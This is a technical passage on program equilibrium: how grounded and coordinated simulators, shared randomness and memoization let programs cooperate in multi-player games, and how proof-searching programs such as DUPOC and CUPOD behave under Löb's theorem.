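So far, each call has started at most one simulation, so the nested calls formed a single chain that one grounded call was enough to end. But in a three-player game, a program may have to check both of its partners, and even with two players, strategies such as grim trigger need several simulations per call. Each call that doesn't ground then starts two or more new calls, and each of those can do the same.

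### Why two simulations per call are too many

Suppose three players submit programs that, with probability ε, cooperate without simulating, and otherwise simulate both partners. The first call starts 2(1 − ε) simulations on average, these start 4(1 − ε)² more, and so on. With ε = 0.01, there are on average 926 calls at depth 10, and all of them must finish.

Cooper and colleagues work out the chance that such a run ever ends. Let f(t) be the probability that its nesting depth is at most t. The depth is 0 if the first call grounds, so f(0) = ε. The depth is at most t if the first call grounds, or if both of the simulations it starts have a depth of at most t − 1:

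f(t) = ε + (1 − ε) f(t − 1)²

If f(t − 1) is at most ε/(1 − ε), then f(t) is at most ε + ε²/(1 − ε), which equals ε/(1 − ε). Since f(0) is below this bound, f(t) never exceeds it. For any ε below 1/2, the bound is less than 1, so some runs never end.

| ε | Average number of simulations each call starts | Chance that a run ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 1.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 11.1% |
| 1/3 | 1.33 | 50% |
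| 1/2 | 1 | 100% |

With ε = 0.01, the first call grounds in nearly all the runs that end. In the real game, all three programs must finish, each with its own random draws, which happens about once in 970,000 matches.

Whether every run ends depends on the average number of simulations that a call starts directly. If that number is above one, some runs never end. If it is exactly one, as in the last row, every run ends but the average running time is infinite. The average running time is finite only if the number is below one. To guarantee that every run ends, a program that simulates all of its partners whenever it doesn't ground therefore needs an ε of at least 1/2 with two partners and at least 0.9 with ten. With ten partners, it would then simulate them at most a tenth of the time. Even an ε of 1/2 is well above 1/3, the highest value at which grounded simulators still deter defection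 in the two-player prisoner's dilemma used so far.

### When one simulation is enough

A program can stay within the rule by simulating only one partner, chosen at random. Cooper and colleagues show that this works in a three-player version of the prisoner's dilemma. A player who cooperates gives 1 point to everyone, including themselves, and a player who defects keeps 2 points. Everyone gets 3 points if all cooperate and 2 if all defect, but a player always gets 1 more by defecting.

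Each program grounds on cooperation with probability ε, and otherwise simulates one of the other two and copies it. Suppose player 1 switches to a program that defects with probability q. Player 2's program simulates player 1 directly with probability (1 − ε)/2, and with the same probability it simulates player 3's program, which may itself have copied a defection. If p is the probability that each of them defects, then

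p = (1 − ε)q/2 + (1 − ε)p/2,

so p = q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε). Player 1 gains q by defecting and loses 2p, because each of the others withholds a point with probability p. The loss is at least as large as the gain when ε is at most 1/3.

The players could also simulate each other in a circle, with player 1 checking player 2, player 2 checking player 3, and player 3 checking player 1. A defection by player 1 then reaches player 3 with probability 1 − ε and player 2 with probability (1 − ε)². By the same arithmetic, this deters defection for ε up to about 0.38.

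Both schemes work because the punishment is the same whoever started it. A program that sees a defection defects, and this hurts the original defector along with everyone else. In another of Cooper and colleagues' games, the punisher has to know who defected first:

- Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3 points, or defect, which gives the defector alone 8.
- Player 1 can leave things as they are, or take 3 points from player 2 and give them to player 3, or do the reverse. None of this changes player 1's own payoff.

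If everyone cooperates, each player gets 6. A player who defects alone gets 11, a gain of 5. The other player can respond by defecting, which lowers the first defector's payoff by 3, and player 1 can lower it by another 3. It takes both punishments to outweigh the gain.

Suppose players 2 and 3 simulate each other and copy what they see, and player 1 simulates one of them at random. Ignoring the small effect of ε, player 3 defects if player 2 does. Player 1 sees a defection whichever player it simulates, and can't tell whether that player started it or was responding. Player 1 then takes 3 points from player 2 half the time and gives player 2 an extra 3 the other half. These effects cancel out on average, so player 2 still gains 2 points by defecting.

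If player 1 always checks player 2 instead, player 2 loses 6 points by defecting. But when player 3 defects, player 2 copies the defection, and player 1 then punishes player 2 by handing 3 points to player 3. Player 3 ends up 5 points ahead. Cooper and colleagues prove that no other way of dividing the single simulation solves the problem.

### Stopping every simulation at the same number

The runs above fail to end because each simulation draws its own random numbers, so that some branches stop while others keep growing. Cooper and colleagues make all the branches stop together by using the programs described earlier, which read their depth from a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. All the players' programs share this sequence, and the depth, or time step, is T, the count of numbers before the first one below ε. If T is 0, the program plays an opening move. Otherwise it runs every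 program, including a copy of itself, on shortened versions of the sequence:

```
coordinated_simulator(partners, sequence):
    T = count of numbers before the first one below ε
    for round = 1 to T:
        shorter = sequence without its first (T + 1 − round) numbers
        for each player j:
            history[round][j] = run program j on shorter
    return the strategy's response to history
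```

Cooper and colleagues call this program the correlated εGroundedπBot, where π stands for the strategy in the last line. Suppose that three players submit it with ε = 0.1 and that the shared sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.81, 0.04. The fourth number is the first below 0.1, so T is 3, and each real program does the following:

```
round 1: run all three programs on 0.04, ...               (T = 0)
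round 2: run all three programs on 0.81, 0.04, ...         (T = 1)
round 3: run all three programs on 0.35, 0.81, 0.04, ...   (T = 2)
round 4: choose the real action                            (T = 3)
```

In round 1, the simulated programs read 0.04 first, so they play their opening moves. In round 2, they read one number before 0.04, so they simulate round 1 and then respond to it. In round 3, they simulate rounds 1 and 2. Each branch ends when it reaches 0.04, however many branches there are. As before, a simulated program can't use its depth to detect that it is being simulated.

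The real programs now have a full history of three rounds to respond to, as in a repeated game, so a punisher can tell who defected first. If player 3 defects in round 2 and player 2 responds in round 3, player 1 sees both moves in order and takes the points from player 3. Grim trigger and "win-stay, lose-switch" also become possible, since the history includes the program's own moves.

Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for any number of players. If all the programs use the same, small enough ε, they can reach any payoffs that the players could get by coordinating their actions, as long as each player gets more than at the threat point.

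#### Different values of ε and different programs

Cooper and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that coordinated simulators finish with probability 1 even if their values of ε differ, provided all are above zero. We can see why by measuring every program's time step with the smallest ε. Each simulation receives a shorter sequence than the program that started it, so this measure falls by at least one with every call. When it reaches zero, the next number is below everyone's ε, so no program simulates further.

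The smallest ε therefore determines how long the run lasts. If two players choose 0.1 and the third chooses 0.01, the number 0.04 stops the first two programs, but the third continues until a number falls below 0.01. With two ordinary grounded simulators, by contrast, the program that grounds more often ends most runs. The run also no longer matches a repeated game exactly, as Oesterheld explains to Filan, because the round is no longer the same for every program.

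Their Theorem 3 covers a player who submits some other program. The run still ends with probability 1 if that program meets five conditions:

- It never simulates itself against its real partners.
- It removes no more than a fixed number of entries from the shared sequence before passing it on.
- It starts only finitely many simulations directly.
- It finishes whenever those simulations finish.
- It never passes on a sequence that has no chance of coming up at random. On a sequence made up entirely of 0.5s, for example, the other programs would search for a number below ε forever.

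A plain simulator qualifies, since it simulates only its partner and can pass on the whole sequence. The proof relies on a stretch of consecutive numbers that are all below the smallest ε. If the outside program removes up to two numbers, the stretch must contain three. The partners then ground immediately, wherever in the stretch the outside program makes them start. With ε = 0.1, such a stretch takes about 1,110 numbers to appear on average, so although the theorem shows that the run ends, it may take a long time.

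### Storing results instead of repeating them

Stopping together keeps the run finite, but the number of simulations still grows exponentially with T. In the example above, each program at T = 1 runs three simulations. A program at T = 2 runs six directly, and three of those each run three more, for a total of 15. At T = 3 the total is 63. The general formula for three players is 4^T − 1.

Almost all of this work is repetition. Two runs of the same program on the same sequence always give the same answer, and only three different runs exist for each round. A computer can store each result the first time and look it up afterwards, a technique called memoization.

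| T | Simulations without stored results | Simulations with stored results |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63 | 9 |
| 10 | about 1 million | 30 |
| 20 | about 1.1 trillion | 60 |
| 99 | 4 × 10⁵⁹ | 297 |

The last row is the average time step for ε = 0.01. Cooper and colleagues' Theorem 4 shows that the average running time is infinite without stored results if at least two programs have an ε below 1/2. If the strategies themselves run in polynomial time, storing results makes the average running time finite, and it grows only polynomially in 1/ε, where ε is the smallest value any player chose. For a strategy that reads through the history once, the bound grows with 1/ε², so dividing ε by ten multiplies the bound by about a hundred.

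Storing results also removes most of the extra computation that nesting requires. The program fills in its history from round 1 upwards, so it already has the results for rounds 1 and 2 when it simulates round 3. If all players use the same ε, no simulation has to start another one, and the nesting depth never exceeds 1. The overhead factor c then applies once instead of once per level.

Suppose two players use programs that respond only to the previous round, with ε = 0.01, c = 2 and 10 steps of work per simulation. A budget of about 27,500 steps covers 687 rounds and keeps time-outs to about 0.1% of matches. Ordinary grounded simulators needed about 6.4 × 10²⁰⁷ steps for the same reliability. They can't store results this way because each call draws fresh random numbers and may give a different answer.

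### What private random numbers lose

The design also runs without a shared sequence if each program uses its own private sequence and passes shortened versions of it to its simulations. Every branch within one program's run still stops at the same number, so halting and memoization work as before. But player 2's run no longer matches player 3's, and each may see a different history. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this drawback with a game among three pirates.

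The pirates have 30 gold pieces to share, and each can cooperate, defect by running off with the gold, or hire a lawyer.

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If any defect and fewer than two hire lawyers, the first one or two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and the others get nothing. The rest of the gold falls into the sea.
- If at least two hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the third pirate does.
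- If one hires a lawyer and the other two cooperate, the one with the lawyer gets 9 and the others get 10.

A pirate who defects alone gains 4. Pirate 1 is first in line for the gold, so the other two can bring pirate 1 below 10 only if they both hire lawyers in the same match.

With a shared sequence, pirates 2 and 3 see the same history, and both hire lawyers in every round after a defection. A defector gains 4 points in one round and loses 1 in each later round, with an average of (1 − ε)/ε later rounds. If ε is at most 1/5, this threat deters defection and all three pirates cooperate.

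With private sequences, pirate 1 can submit a program that reads the number just after the one that ended its count. The program defects if that number is below 3/4 and cooperates otherwise. Removing numbers from the front of a sequence leaves this number in place, so all the simulations within pirate 2's run read the same one. Pirate 2 therefore sees pirate 1 defect in every round with probability 3/4, and in no rounds otherwise. The same is true of pirate 3, whose sequence is different. Looking back over more rounds doesn't help either of them.

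The other two pirates both hire lawyers in 9/16 of matches, which leaves pirate 1 with 9. In the other 7/16, pirate 1 gets 14 when defecting and 10 when cooperating, averaging 13. Pirate 1 therefore averages 10.75 across all matches, more than the 10 from always cooperating. If the others punish by defecting instead, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66. Cooper and colleagues show that no mixture of the two punishments does better, so these programs have no equilibrium in which all three pirates always cooperate.

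#### Could a better simulator do it?

The failure isn't specific to this design. Cooper and colleagues prove that if the pirates' random numbers are private and their programs halt and produce output independently, programs that use their partners' code only by running it can't sustain full cooperation. The result holds whatever distribution each pirate's time step follows.

The proof uses the fact that a defection at one time step is visible only from later steps. Let t be the latest time step that pirate 1 reaches with a probability of at least 3/4, and suppose pirate 1 defects at t and every later step. To deter this, pirate 2 must see the defection with a probability d large enough that 4p(1 − d) is no more than d, where p is the probability that pirate 1 defects. Since p is at least 3/4, d must also be at least 3/4, even if pirate 3 always notices. Pirate 2 must therefore reach step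 t + 1 with a probability of at least 3/4. Now suppose pirate 2 defects from step t + 1 on. By the same reasoning, pirate 1 must reach step t + 2 with a probability of at least 3/4. This contradicts the choice of t as the latest step that pirate 1 reaches with that probability.

The exact-copy program works in the pirate game. It hires a lawyer if any partner's text differs from its own, so if one pirate deviates, both of the others are certain to respond, and they need no random numbers to do so. In this game, then, a group without shared randomness has to choose between full cooperation and programs that tolerate differences in wording.

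#### Where private numbers are enough

In many games, punishments don't have to coincide. In the game where player 1 moves points between the other two, each player's action adds or subtracts a fixed amount whatever the others do, so the two punishments can fall in different matches as long as each is frequent enough. A player who defects with probability q gains 5q and loses at least 6q(1 − ε), so private sequences are sufficient if ε is below 1/6. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for all games of this additive kind, except that the players can no longer reach payoffs that require them to coordinate random choices.

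Running several simulations can make up for private randomness if only one player simulates. In one of Cooper and colleagues' trust games, player 1 has 3 dollars and can keep them or send them to player 2. Sending doubles the money to 6 dollars, and player 2 can then keep it all or return 4. Suppose player 1's program simulates player 2's program once and sends the money if the simulated program returns 4. If player 2's program independently keeps everything with probability q on each run, player 2 averages (1 − q)(2 + 4q) dollars. When q is small, this is more than the 2 dollars player 2 would get by always returning 4. At q = 0.1, the average is 2.16.

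If player 1's program instead runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both are fair, player 2 averages (1 − q)²(2 + 4q). This is below 2 for every positive q (at q = 0.1 it is 1.94), so player 2 does best with a program that always returns 4. That program runs no simulations, so player 1's program can simulate it any number of times without starting a regress.

### Handing the simulations to a shared device

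The players can leave the timing to a device they all trust, instead of having each program shorten a sequence. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, use such a device in games where players hold private information, such as a country's military strength. Each program reveals its player's information and plays an agreed action if the other programs do the same. To check this, a program must simulate both whether each partner discloses and how it acts, so the calls multiply even with two players.

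Their device reads the call stack and draws one random number for each level of nesting. Each call can read the numbers for its own level and the next, but not which level it is on, so that programs can't tell simulations from the real game. If both numbers are below ε, every call at that level cooperates without running more simulations, and the run ends. With ε = 0.01, this first happens after about 10,000 levels on average. The programs finish with probability 1, but since the calls multiply at each level, a typical run would be far too long for any computer without some way of avoiding repeated work.

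A player might submit a program that makes the others run forever. To prevent this, DiGiovanni and Clifton cut off some of the calls as soon as the simulated program tries to call another one. As a result, their program will occasionally punish a partner that would have cooperated if it had been allowed to finish. They also prove only an approximate equilibrium, in which a player can gain a little by switching programs. With a highest payoff of 5 and ε = 0.01, that gain is at most about 0.1.

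Cooper and colleagues point out that this device does work that their own programs must do themselves. It also gives a program its partners' exact probabilities for each action, while Cooper and colleagues' programs get only one sampled action at a time.

In the joint simulation of Kovarik and colleagues, a device does all the simulating instead of the players' programs. Each program only takes a history and returns an action. The device sets the number of levels, runs all the programs to get their opening moves, adds these to the history, runs the programs again, and continues until it reaches the real game. The calls form a single chain however many players there are. With three players and a 1% chance of stopping at each level, the device makes about 300 program runs per match on average, including the three in the real game. It needs no memoization because it never repeats a run. Kovarik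 and colleagues get a folk theorem for any number of players.

Kovarik and colleagues describe a case in which such a device would be easy to build. Alice and Bob each want to give more to a charity if the other does too, and both authorise a third person, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 on their behalf. Each gives Cecile a program that reads a list of earlier donations and returns an amount. Cecile runs the joint simulation and donates the amounts returned in the last round. Alice and Bob don't need to read each other's code, and their programs have no information that would show whether a round is real. If the programs had to make the payments themselves, Cecile would need to build convincing copies of two online banks to simulate them. They suggest that cryptography might eventually let the players run the device together without Cecile.

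### What the designs assume about time and computing power

All of these results assume that the programs have unlimited time. Cooper and colleagues even assume that a program can instantly check whether a number is below ε, although the number and ε can agree for any number of digits before they differ. In practice, a program that must finish by a deadline needs a time limit on its simulations and a default output for when that limit is reached. Shared randomness changes the effects of both.

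In the earlier example, ε is 0.01, A's budget covers 1,000 levels, B's covers only 50, and both default to defection. With private draws, both programs cooperated in 16% of matches and chose different actions in 48%. If both instead read one shared sequence and copy the partner's previous move, B times out whenever T is 50 or more. A cooperates if T is exactly 50, because it copies B's cooperation from the round before, but defects if T is any higher. The programs choose different actions in only 0.6% of matches, both cooperate in 39.5%, and both defect in 59.9%.

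Sharing therefore nearly eliminates the mismatch but doesn't prevent the time-outs. The players' average payoffs fall from just over 2 to about 1.8, because a mismatch gives the two players 5 points in total, while mutual defection gives them 2. Sharing still helps because the programs know the depth in advance, so each can use the earlier rule of skipping ahead when the depth exceeds its budget.

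Programs can reuse each other's stored results only if they share a computer, or at least a store. If each program kept its own table, the programs it simulates couldn't use it and would repeat the work. The rules must also specify how much time a lookup counts as using. If it counts as none, a simulation may finish within its time limit only because another program has already computed the result, and the outcome can depend on the order in which the programs run.

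The players have to agree on one source for the shared sequence and, for the folk theorem, on one ε. Oesterheld first told Filan that two players who read different public sequences would stop when both had given the signal. In a note added to the transcript, he corrects this and says that they would be back in the case of private randomness. He considers the need for agreement a disadvantage compared with the original grounded simulator, which doesn't require it.

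The players also have to agree on how to treat private random numbers. Programs sometimes need these even when they share a random sequence, because anyone can predict a choice based on the shared one. In Cooper and colleagues' design, if a simulated program reads its private numbers, the simulation returns a marker instead of an action, and the other programs can punish the program that read them. But they must not treat a program as at fault for using private numbers to punish another. Filan objects that players might not expect a penalty for using their own random numbers, and Oesterheld agrees that this is a reasonable concern.

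Players without a trusted source can make a shared sequence themselves. Their programs can combine random strings, as in Fortnow's method for coordinating actions, and use the result to seed a random number generator. But a finite string can produce only finitely many sequences, so there is again a maximum depth at which a program can safely defect. Cooper and colleagues expect this maximum to be hard to exploit when the strings are long, because finding it would mean working through every possible sequence.

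A joint device has a single budget, so the players can't have mismatched limits, but a known limit still causes problems. Kovarik and colleagues consider a device that goes one level deeper with probability 0.8 and can run at most three nested simulations. It reaches the limit in 51% of matches, and the real players then know that nobody is simulating them. If the device always simulated up to the limit, the problem would be worse, because the real players would always know. An uncertain limit is less harmful. Kovarik and colleagues imagine an operator who has to pull a lever for each new level and will stop at some unpredictable point. The correspondence with a repeated game holds even if the chance of another level changes along the way, and players can still cooperate if that chance stays high enough at every depth.

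## Do programs that search for proofs avoid the regress and the mismatch?

A simulator finds out what its partner does by running it, so its running time depends on the partner's. A program can instead treat the partner's code as a piece of mathematics and look for a proof that the partner will cooperate. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a program of this kind called DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". Its limit, k, is the length of the longest proof it considers:

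```
dupoc_k(partner):
    for each text of at most k characters, in alphabetical order:
        if the text is a valid proof that partner(dupoc_k) = cooperate:
            return cooperate
    return defect
```

A version without the limit appeared in 2014 under the name FairBot, and Oesterheld traces the idea to unpublished work by Slepnev.

The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard list of axioms about whole numbers, or an extension of it. Numbers can encode any text, including programs and proofs, so arithmetic can express statements about what a program returns and which statements have proofs. Checking a proof is mechanical because each line must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines.

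DUPOC never runs its partner and searches only the finitely many texts of up to k characters, so its search ends against every partner, even one that loops forever. Stalling doesn't work either. As long as the axioms prove only true statements, DUPOC cooperates only with partners that cooperate, so a staller gets 1, no partner gets more than 3, and DUPOC's owner never gets 0.

The partner's owner has less protection. With k = 10, DUPOC defects against a program that always cooperates, because no proof fits into ten characters, and that program's owner gets 0. With k = 1 billion, DUPOC finds a proof and both players get 3. A cooperative partner also gets 0 if its code is so tangled that proving it cooperates takes more than k characters. Critch and colleagues describe this as rewarding "legible" cooperation.

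### Why do two copies seem bound to defect?

Suppose both players submit DUPOC with the same k. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other cooperates. That proof would apparently have to show that there is a proof that there is a proof, and so on. No text of k characters can hold an endless chain, so both searches should fail and both programs should defect.

Critch and colleagues put this question to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty at several talks, and gave them around five minutes to discuss it in small groups. About 95% predicted defection. In fact, if k is large enough, both programs find a proof and cooperate, so each player gets 3.

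Two copies of DUPOC seem at first to have two consistent outcomes, as two plain simulators do. Either a short proof of cooperation exists and both programs find it and cooperate, or no such proof exists and both defect. Nothing selects an outcome for two plain simulators, but a theorem of logic rules out the second outcome for two copies of DUPOC.

### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb published the theorem in 1955. Write □p for the statement that p has a proof, and ⊢ p for the fact that the axioms prove p. The theorem is:

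If ⊢ (□p → p), then ⊢ p.

In words, if the axioms prove that p would be true if it had a proof, then they prove p itself.

The statement □p → p should be true for every p, since whatever the axioms prove is true, but the axioms usually can't prove it. For example, let p be "0 = 1". Then □p → p means that the axioms never prove 0 = 1, and so are consistent. By Löb's theorem, if they proved their own consistency, they would also prove 0 = 1. Consistent axioms of this kind therefore cannot prove their own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

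For DUPOC, the condition follows from the program's code. Let p be "DUPOC cooperates with its copy", and ignore the limit k for now. The argument then has six steps:

1. If p has a proof, DUPOC finds it and cooperates, so □p → p. The axioms can prove this by following the code.
2. There is a sentence Ψ that is equivalent to "if Ψ has a proof, then p", or Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → p). Logicians can construct such a sentence much as programmers write quines.
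3. Suppose Ψ has a proof. By step 2, □Ψ → p then has a proof too. Writing out a check of the proof of Ψ gives a proof of □Ψ. Together, these two proofs give a proof of p, so □Ψ → □p.
4. By steps 1 and 3, □Ψ → p.
5. Step 4 is exactly what Ψ states, so the argument up to here is a proof of Ψ.
6. Since Ψ has a proof, □Ψ holds, and by step 4 so does p.

The proof has a fixed number of steps. Ψ refers to its own provability, so this one sentence replaces an endless series of proofs about proofs.

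### Does the proof fit within the limit?

Real programs can't search proofs of every length. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, showed that the argument still works with a limit, and a journal version followed in 2019. Let □ₙp mean that p has a proof of at most n characters, and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. The bounded theorem says:

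If we can prove that □ₙp(k) → p(k) for all k, where n = f(k), then there is a threshold K such that we can prove that p(k) holds for all k > K.

The function f must grow faster than E(C·lg k) for every constant C. Here lg k is roughly the number of binary digits in k, and E(n) is the length needed to write out the check of an n-character proof, as in step 3. Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in practical systems, in which case f(k) only has to grow faster than the number of digits in k. DUPOC meets this condition easily because its f(k) is k, and a limit of a million has only 20 binary digits.

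The proof has to include k, so its length depends on how many digits k has. The theorem provides one general proof for all k above the threshold. If that proof has N characters, Critch shows that applying it to a particular k takes about 2N + lg k characters, plus a constant. Suppose N were a million. A proof for k = 3 million would then take a little over 2 million characters, so DUPOC would find it. Doubling k to 6 million would let DUPOC search for proofs up to 3 million characters longer, but would add only one binary digit to the proof. For two plain simulators, by contrast, doubling the budget added about one level of nesting and never produced an answer.

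Critch assumed that E grows slowly enough without proving it for a specific system. Duclaux and colleagues prove that in their system E(n) grows no faster than a polynomial of degree 16. That bound is enough because the argument applies E only to proofs that are very short compared with k. Proving the bound takes about 96,000 of the 159,000 lines in their Lean formalization. Language models wrote most of those lines, and Lean's checker verified them.

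None of this work calculates the threshold, so a programmer still doesn't know which k is large enough. If k is too small, both copies of DUPOC defect and each player gets 1.

### How far apart can the two limits be?

Two copies of DUPOC can have different limits, m and n. Critch proves that they cooperate when both limits are above some threshold, however far apart the limits are, provided that each program searches through longer proofs when its partner's code is longer. The program with limit m then searches proofs of up to m + G(ℓ) characters, where ℓ is the length of its partner's code and G is an increasing function.

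The extension makes room for the partner's limit, which the proof has to mention. A limit of 10¹⁰⁰ takes only 333 binary digits, so a program with a limit of a million hardly needs the extension. But if the partner's limit had two million digits, a proof of up to a million characters would be too short to contain the number. The partner's code contains its limit, so the program can use the length of that code to decide how much extra room to allow. If E(n) is proportional to n, slightly more than 6ℓ² extra characters are enough for a partner with ℓ characters of code, or about 6 million when ℓ is 1,000.

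A grounded simulator has to repeat its partner's work, so the smaller budget limited both programs. But a proof that DUPOC cooperates only has to show that DUPOC's search succeeds, and one valid proof is enough to show that, no matter how many useless texts the search also checks.

A limit that is too small still causes both programs to defect. If A's limit is shorter than every proof that B cooperates, A defects. The statement "A cooperates" is then false and has no proof, so B defects too. But the limits never cause one program to cooperate while the other defects, because if A cooperates, it has found a correct proof that B cooperates. Two copies of DUPOC therefore give their owners either 3 each or 1 each, whatever their limits.

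### The default that leads to the opposite action

CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", is DUPOC with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged. It searches for a proof that its partner defects, and it cooperates if the search fails. This seems the friendlier design, because CUPOD never defects against a partner that cooperates. To do so, it would need a proof of the false statement that its partner defects.

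But Löb's theorem applies here too. Let p be "CUPOD defects against its copy". If p has a short enough proof, CUPOD finds it and defects, so □p → p. The theorem then implies p. Critch and colleagues conclude that two copies of CUPOD defect on each other when k is large, so each player gets 1.

The table compares these programs with plain simulators that have equal budgets. The results for DUPOC and CUPOD assume a limit above the threshold.

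| Program submitted by both players | Action if time or proofs run out | Action against a copy | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain simulator | cooperate | cooperate | 3, 3 |
| Plain simulator | defect | defect | 1, 1 |
| DUPOC | defect | cooperate | 3, 3 |
| CUPOD | cooperate | defect | 1, 1 |

Two plain simulators always run out of budget, so each takes its default action. Two copies of a proof searcher both find a proof if their limit k is above the threshold, and then each takes the action written for success. Raising k past the threshold therefore hurts the owners of CUPOD. Each owner gets 3 with k = 10, where both searches fail, but only 1 above the threshold.

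Critch and colleagues describe a program called DIMCID, which searches for a proof that "if I cooperate, my partner defects" and defects if it finds one. Duclaux and colleagues prove that for large k DIMCID defects against every program. Even specialists can misjudge this, since Critch and colleagues pose its outcome against a fixed cooperator as an easy exercise and give mutual cooperation as the answer. A proof that DIMCID defects would show that "I cooperate" is false, and a conditional with a false first part counts as true. Such a proof would therefore complete DIMCID's search and cause it to defect, which is the condition Löb's theorem needs.

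### DUPOC against CUPOD

When DUPOC plays CUPOD, neither program seems to have a self-fulfilling proof to find. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, but left the question open.

The natural argument relies on relabelling. Exchanging "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns DUPOC into CUPOD and CUPOD into DUPOC, so the relabelled match is the original with the seats swapped. If DUPOC cooperates in the original match, CUPOD must defect in the relabelled one, and if DUPOC defects, CUPOD must cooperate. The two programs must therefore play opposite actions. Since DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, DUPOC must defect and CUPOD must cooperate, for payoffs of 5 and 0 respectively.

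Critch and colleagues pointed out a gap in this argument. It swaps the labels in the programs but not inside the proof checker. If the checker encodes cooperation as 0 and defection as 1, for instance, a proof about one action might be slightly shorter than the corresponding proof about the other. One search could then succeed at a limit where the other fails.

Duclaux and colleagues close the gap by building a proof system in which the two actions are interchangeable. It adds two symbols to Peano arithmetic, one for each action, and an axiom that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, which leaves open which is which. Exchanging the symbols throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof with the same number of symbols. The system also has to name programs so that exchanging the symbols in a name of DUPOC gives a name of CUPOD.

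With these changes the relabelling argument is correct. Duclaux and colleagues prove in Lean that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates at every k, however small. The proof requires both programs to have the same k. If DUPOC has limit m and CUPOD has a different limit n, relabelling only relates their match to the one with the limits swapped, so it no longer determines the outcome.

### Proving that a search fails

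A program can prove that its partner's search succeeds by giving the proof that the partner would find. To prove that a search fails, it has to rule out every possible proof. Duclaux and colleagues show that this can take more than k characters even when the failed search covers only k, using a program they call AntiBot:

```
antibot_k(partner):
    search up to k characters for a proof that antibot_k(antibot_k) = defect
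    if the search finds one: return cooperate
    return defect
```

If AntiBot found a proof of at most k characters that its own copy defects, it would cooperate. The copy would do the same, so the proof would be wrong. The search must therefore fail, and AntiBot defects. It is then true that AntiBot defects against its copy, but every proof of this is longer than k characters. One such proof lists every text of at most k characters and checks that none of them proves that the copy defects.

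Proving that a search of length n fails requires, roughly, proving that no contradiction of length n exists, because if the axioms had a short contradiction, they would have short proofs of everything and no search would fail. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) gives the known bounds on the length of such a proof in Peano arithmetic. Harvey Friedman proved that the shortest one has at least n^a characters for some a above zero, and Pavel Pudlák proved that its length is at most a polynomial in n. For one kind of proof system, *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) reports a stronger lower bound, proportional to n/log² n. This is less than n, so nobody knows whether the proof fits into about n characters.

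Because of this gap, the outcomes of some simple matches are unknown. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that cooperates with everyone except CUPOD, and that tests whether its partner is CUPOD by searching for a proof of up to k characters. Against DUPOC, this search fails and the program cooperates. To cooperate in return, DUPOC has to prove within its own limit that the search fails. If both limits are k, nobody knows whether it can. If the proof fits, each side gets 3. Otherwise DUPOC defects, and its owner gets 5 while the other side gets 0.

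#### What this implies for unequal limits

The bounds determine the outcome of this match when the limits are far enough apart. If DUPOC's limit is larger than the polynomial upper bound, the proof fits within it and both programs cooperate. If DUPOC's limit is well below the lower bound, no proof fits within it and DUPOC defects.

The same reasoning gives the outcome of DUPOC against CUPOD when both limits are large and one is exponentially larger than the other. Duclaux and colleagues proved the first row below, and the other two are calculated here from the bounds.

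| Limits | DUPOC | CUPOD | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | defects | cooperates | 5, 0 |
| DUPOC's far larger | cooperates | cooperates | 3, 3 |
| CUPOD's far larger | defects | defects | 1, 1 |

In the second row, CUPOD would need a proof that DUPOC's much longer search fails in order to defect. No such proof fits within CUPOD's limit, so CUPOD cooperates. DUPOC's limit is long enough for a proof that lists every text CUPOD can check and shows that none is the proof CUPOD needs. DUPOC therefore proves that CUPOD cooperates, and cooperates too. The third row follows by relabelling.

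As with plain simulators whose budgets are far apart, the program with the smaller limit plays its default and the other matches it. Proof search avoids the mismatch when cooperation depends on both searches succeeding, as with two copies of DUPOC. When an outcome depends on a failed search, the relative sizes of the limits matter, and raising a program's limit can lower its owner's payoff. For example, DUPOC's owner gets 5 when DUPOC's limit equals CUPOD's, but 3 when it is far larger.

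PrudentBot has a similar problem. To exploit fixed cooperators, it adds a second condition to DUPOC's and cooperates only if it can also prove that its partner defects against a fixed defector. DUPOC does defect against a fixed defector, but only because its search fails. For the second proof, the version of PrudentBot without limits therefore also assumes that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Duclaux and colleagues note that a version with limits can't solve the problem this way and can only allow a longer search. If all the searches have the same limit, nobody knows whether PrudentBot and DUPOC get 3 each or 1 each.

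### Asking an oracle instead

A reflective oracle, the idealised device that Taylor's NicerBot uses, removes running time from the problem. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines it as a device that takes a program and a probability p, and reports whether the program returns 1 with a probability above or below p. The program may consult the same oracle. If the program returns 1 with probability exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

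The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself returns 1 with probability above one half, and then does the opposite. Any definite answer would be wrong, but if the oracle answers each way half the time, the program returns 1 exactly half the time and both answers are allowed.

Two programs can query the oracle about each other in this way without any nesting, because neither has to run the other. But more than one set of answers can be consistent. Suppose each program cooperates if the oracle reports that its partner cooperates with a probability above one half. It is then consistent for both to cooperate or for both to defect. It is also consistent for each to cooperate half the time, which gives an average payoff of 2.25. Different reflective oracles can produce different outcomes, and the definition doesn't favour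 cooperation.

Adding an ε solves this only if the program copies its partner's probability of cooperating, as NicerBot does. With the yes-or-no question above and ε = 0.01, both programs could still cooperate only 1% of the time. The oracle would correctly report that each partner's probability of cooperating is below one half, so each program would defect except when ε makes it cooperate.

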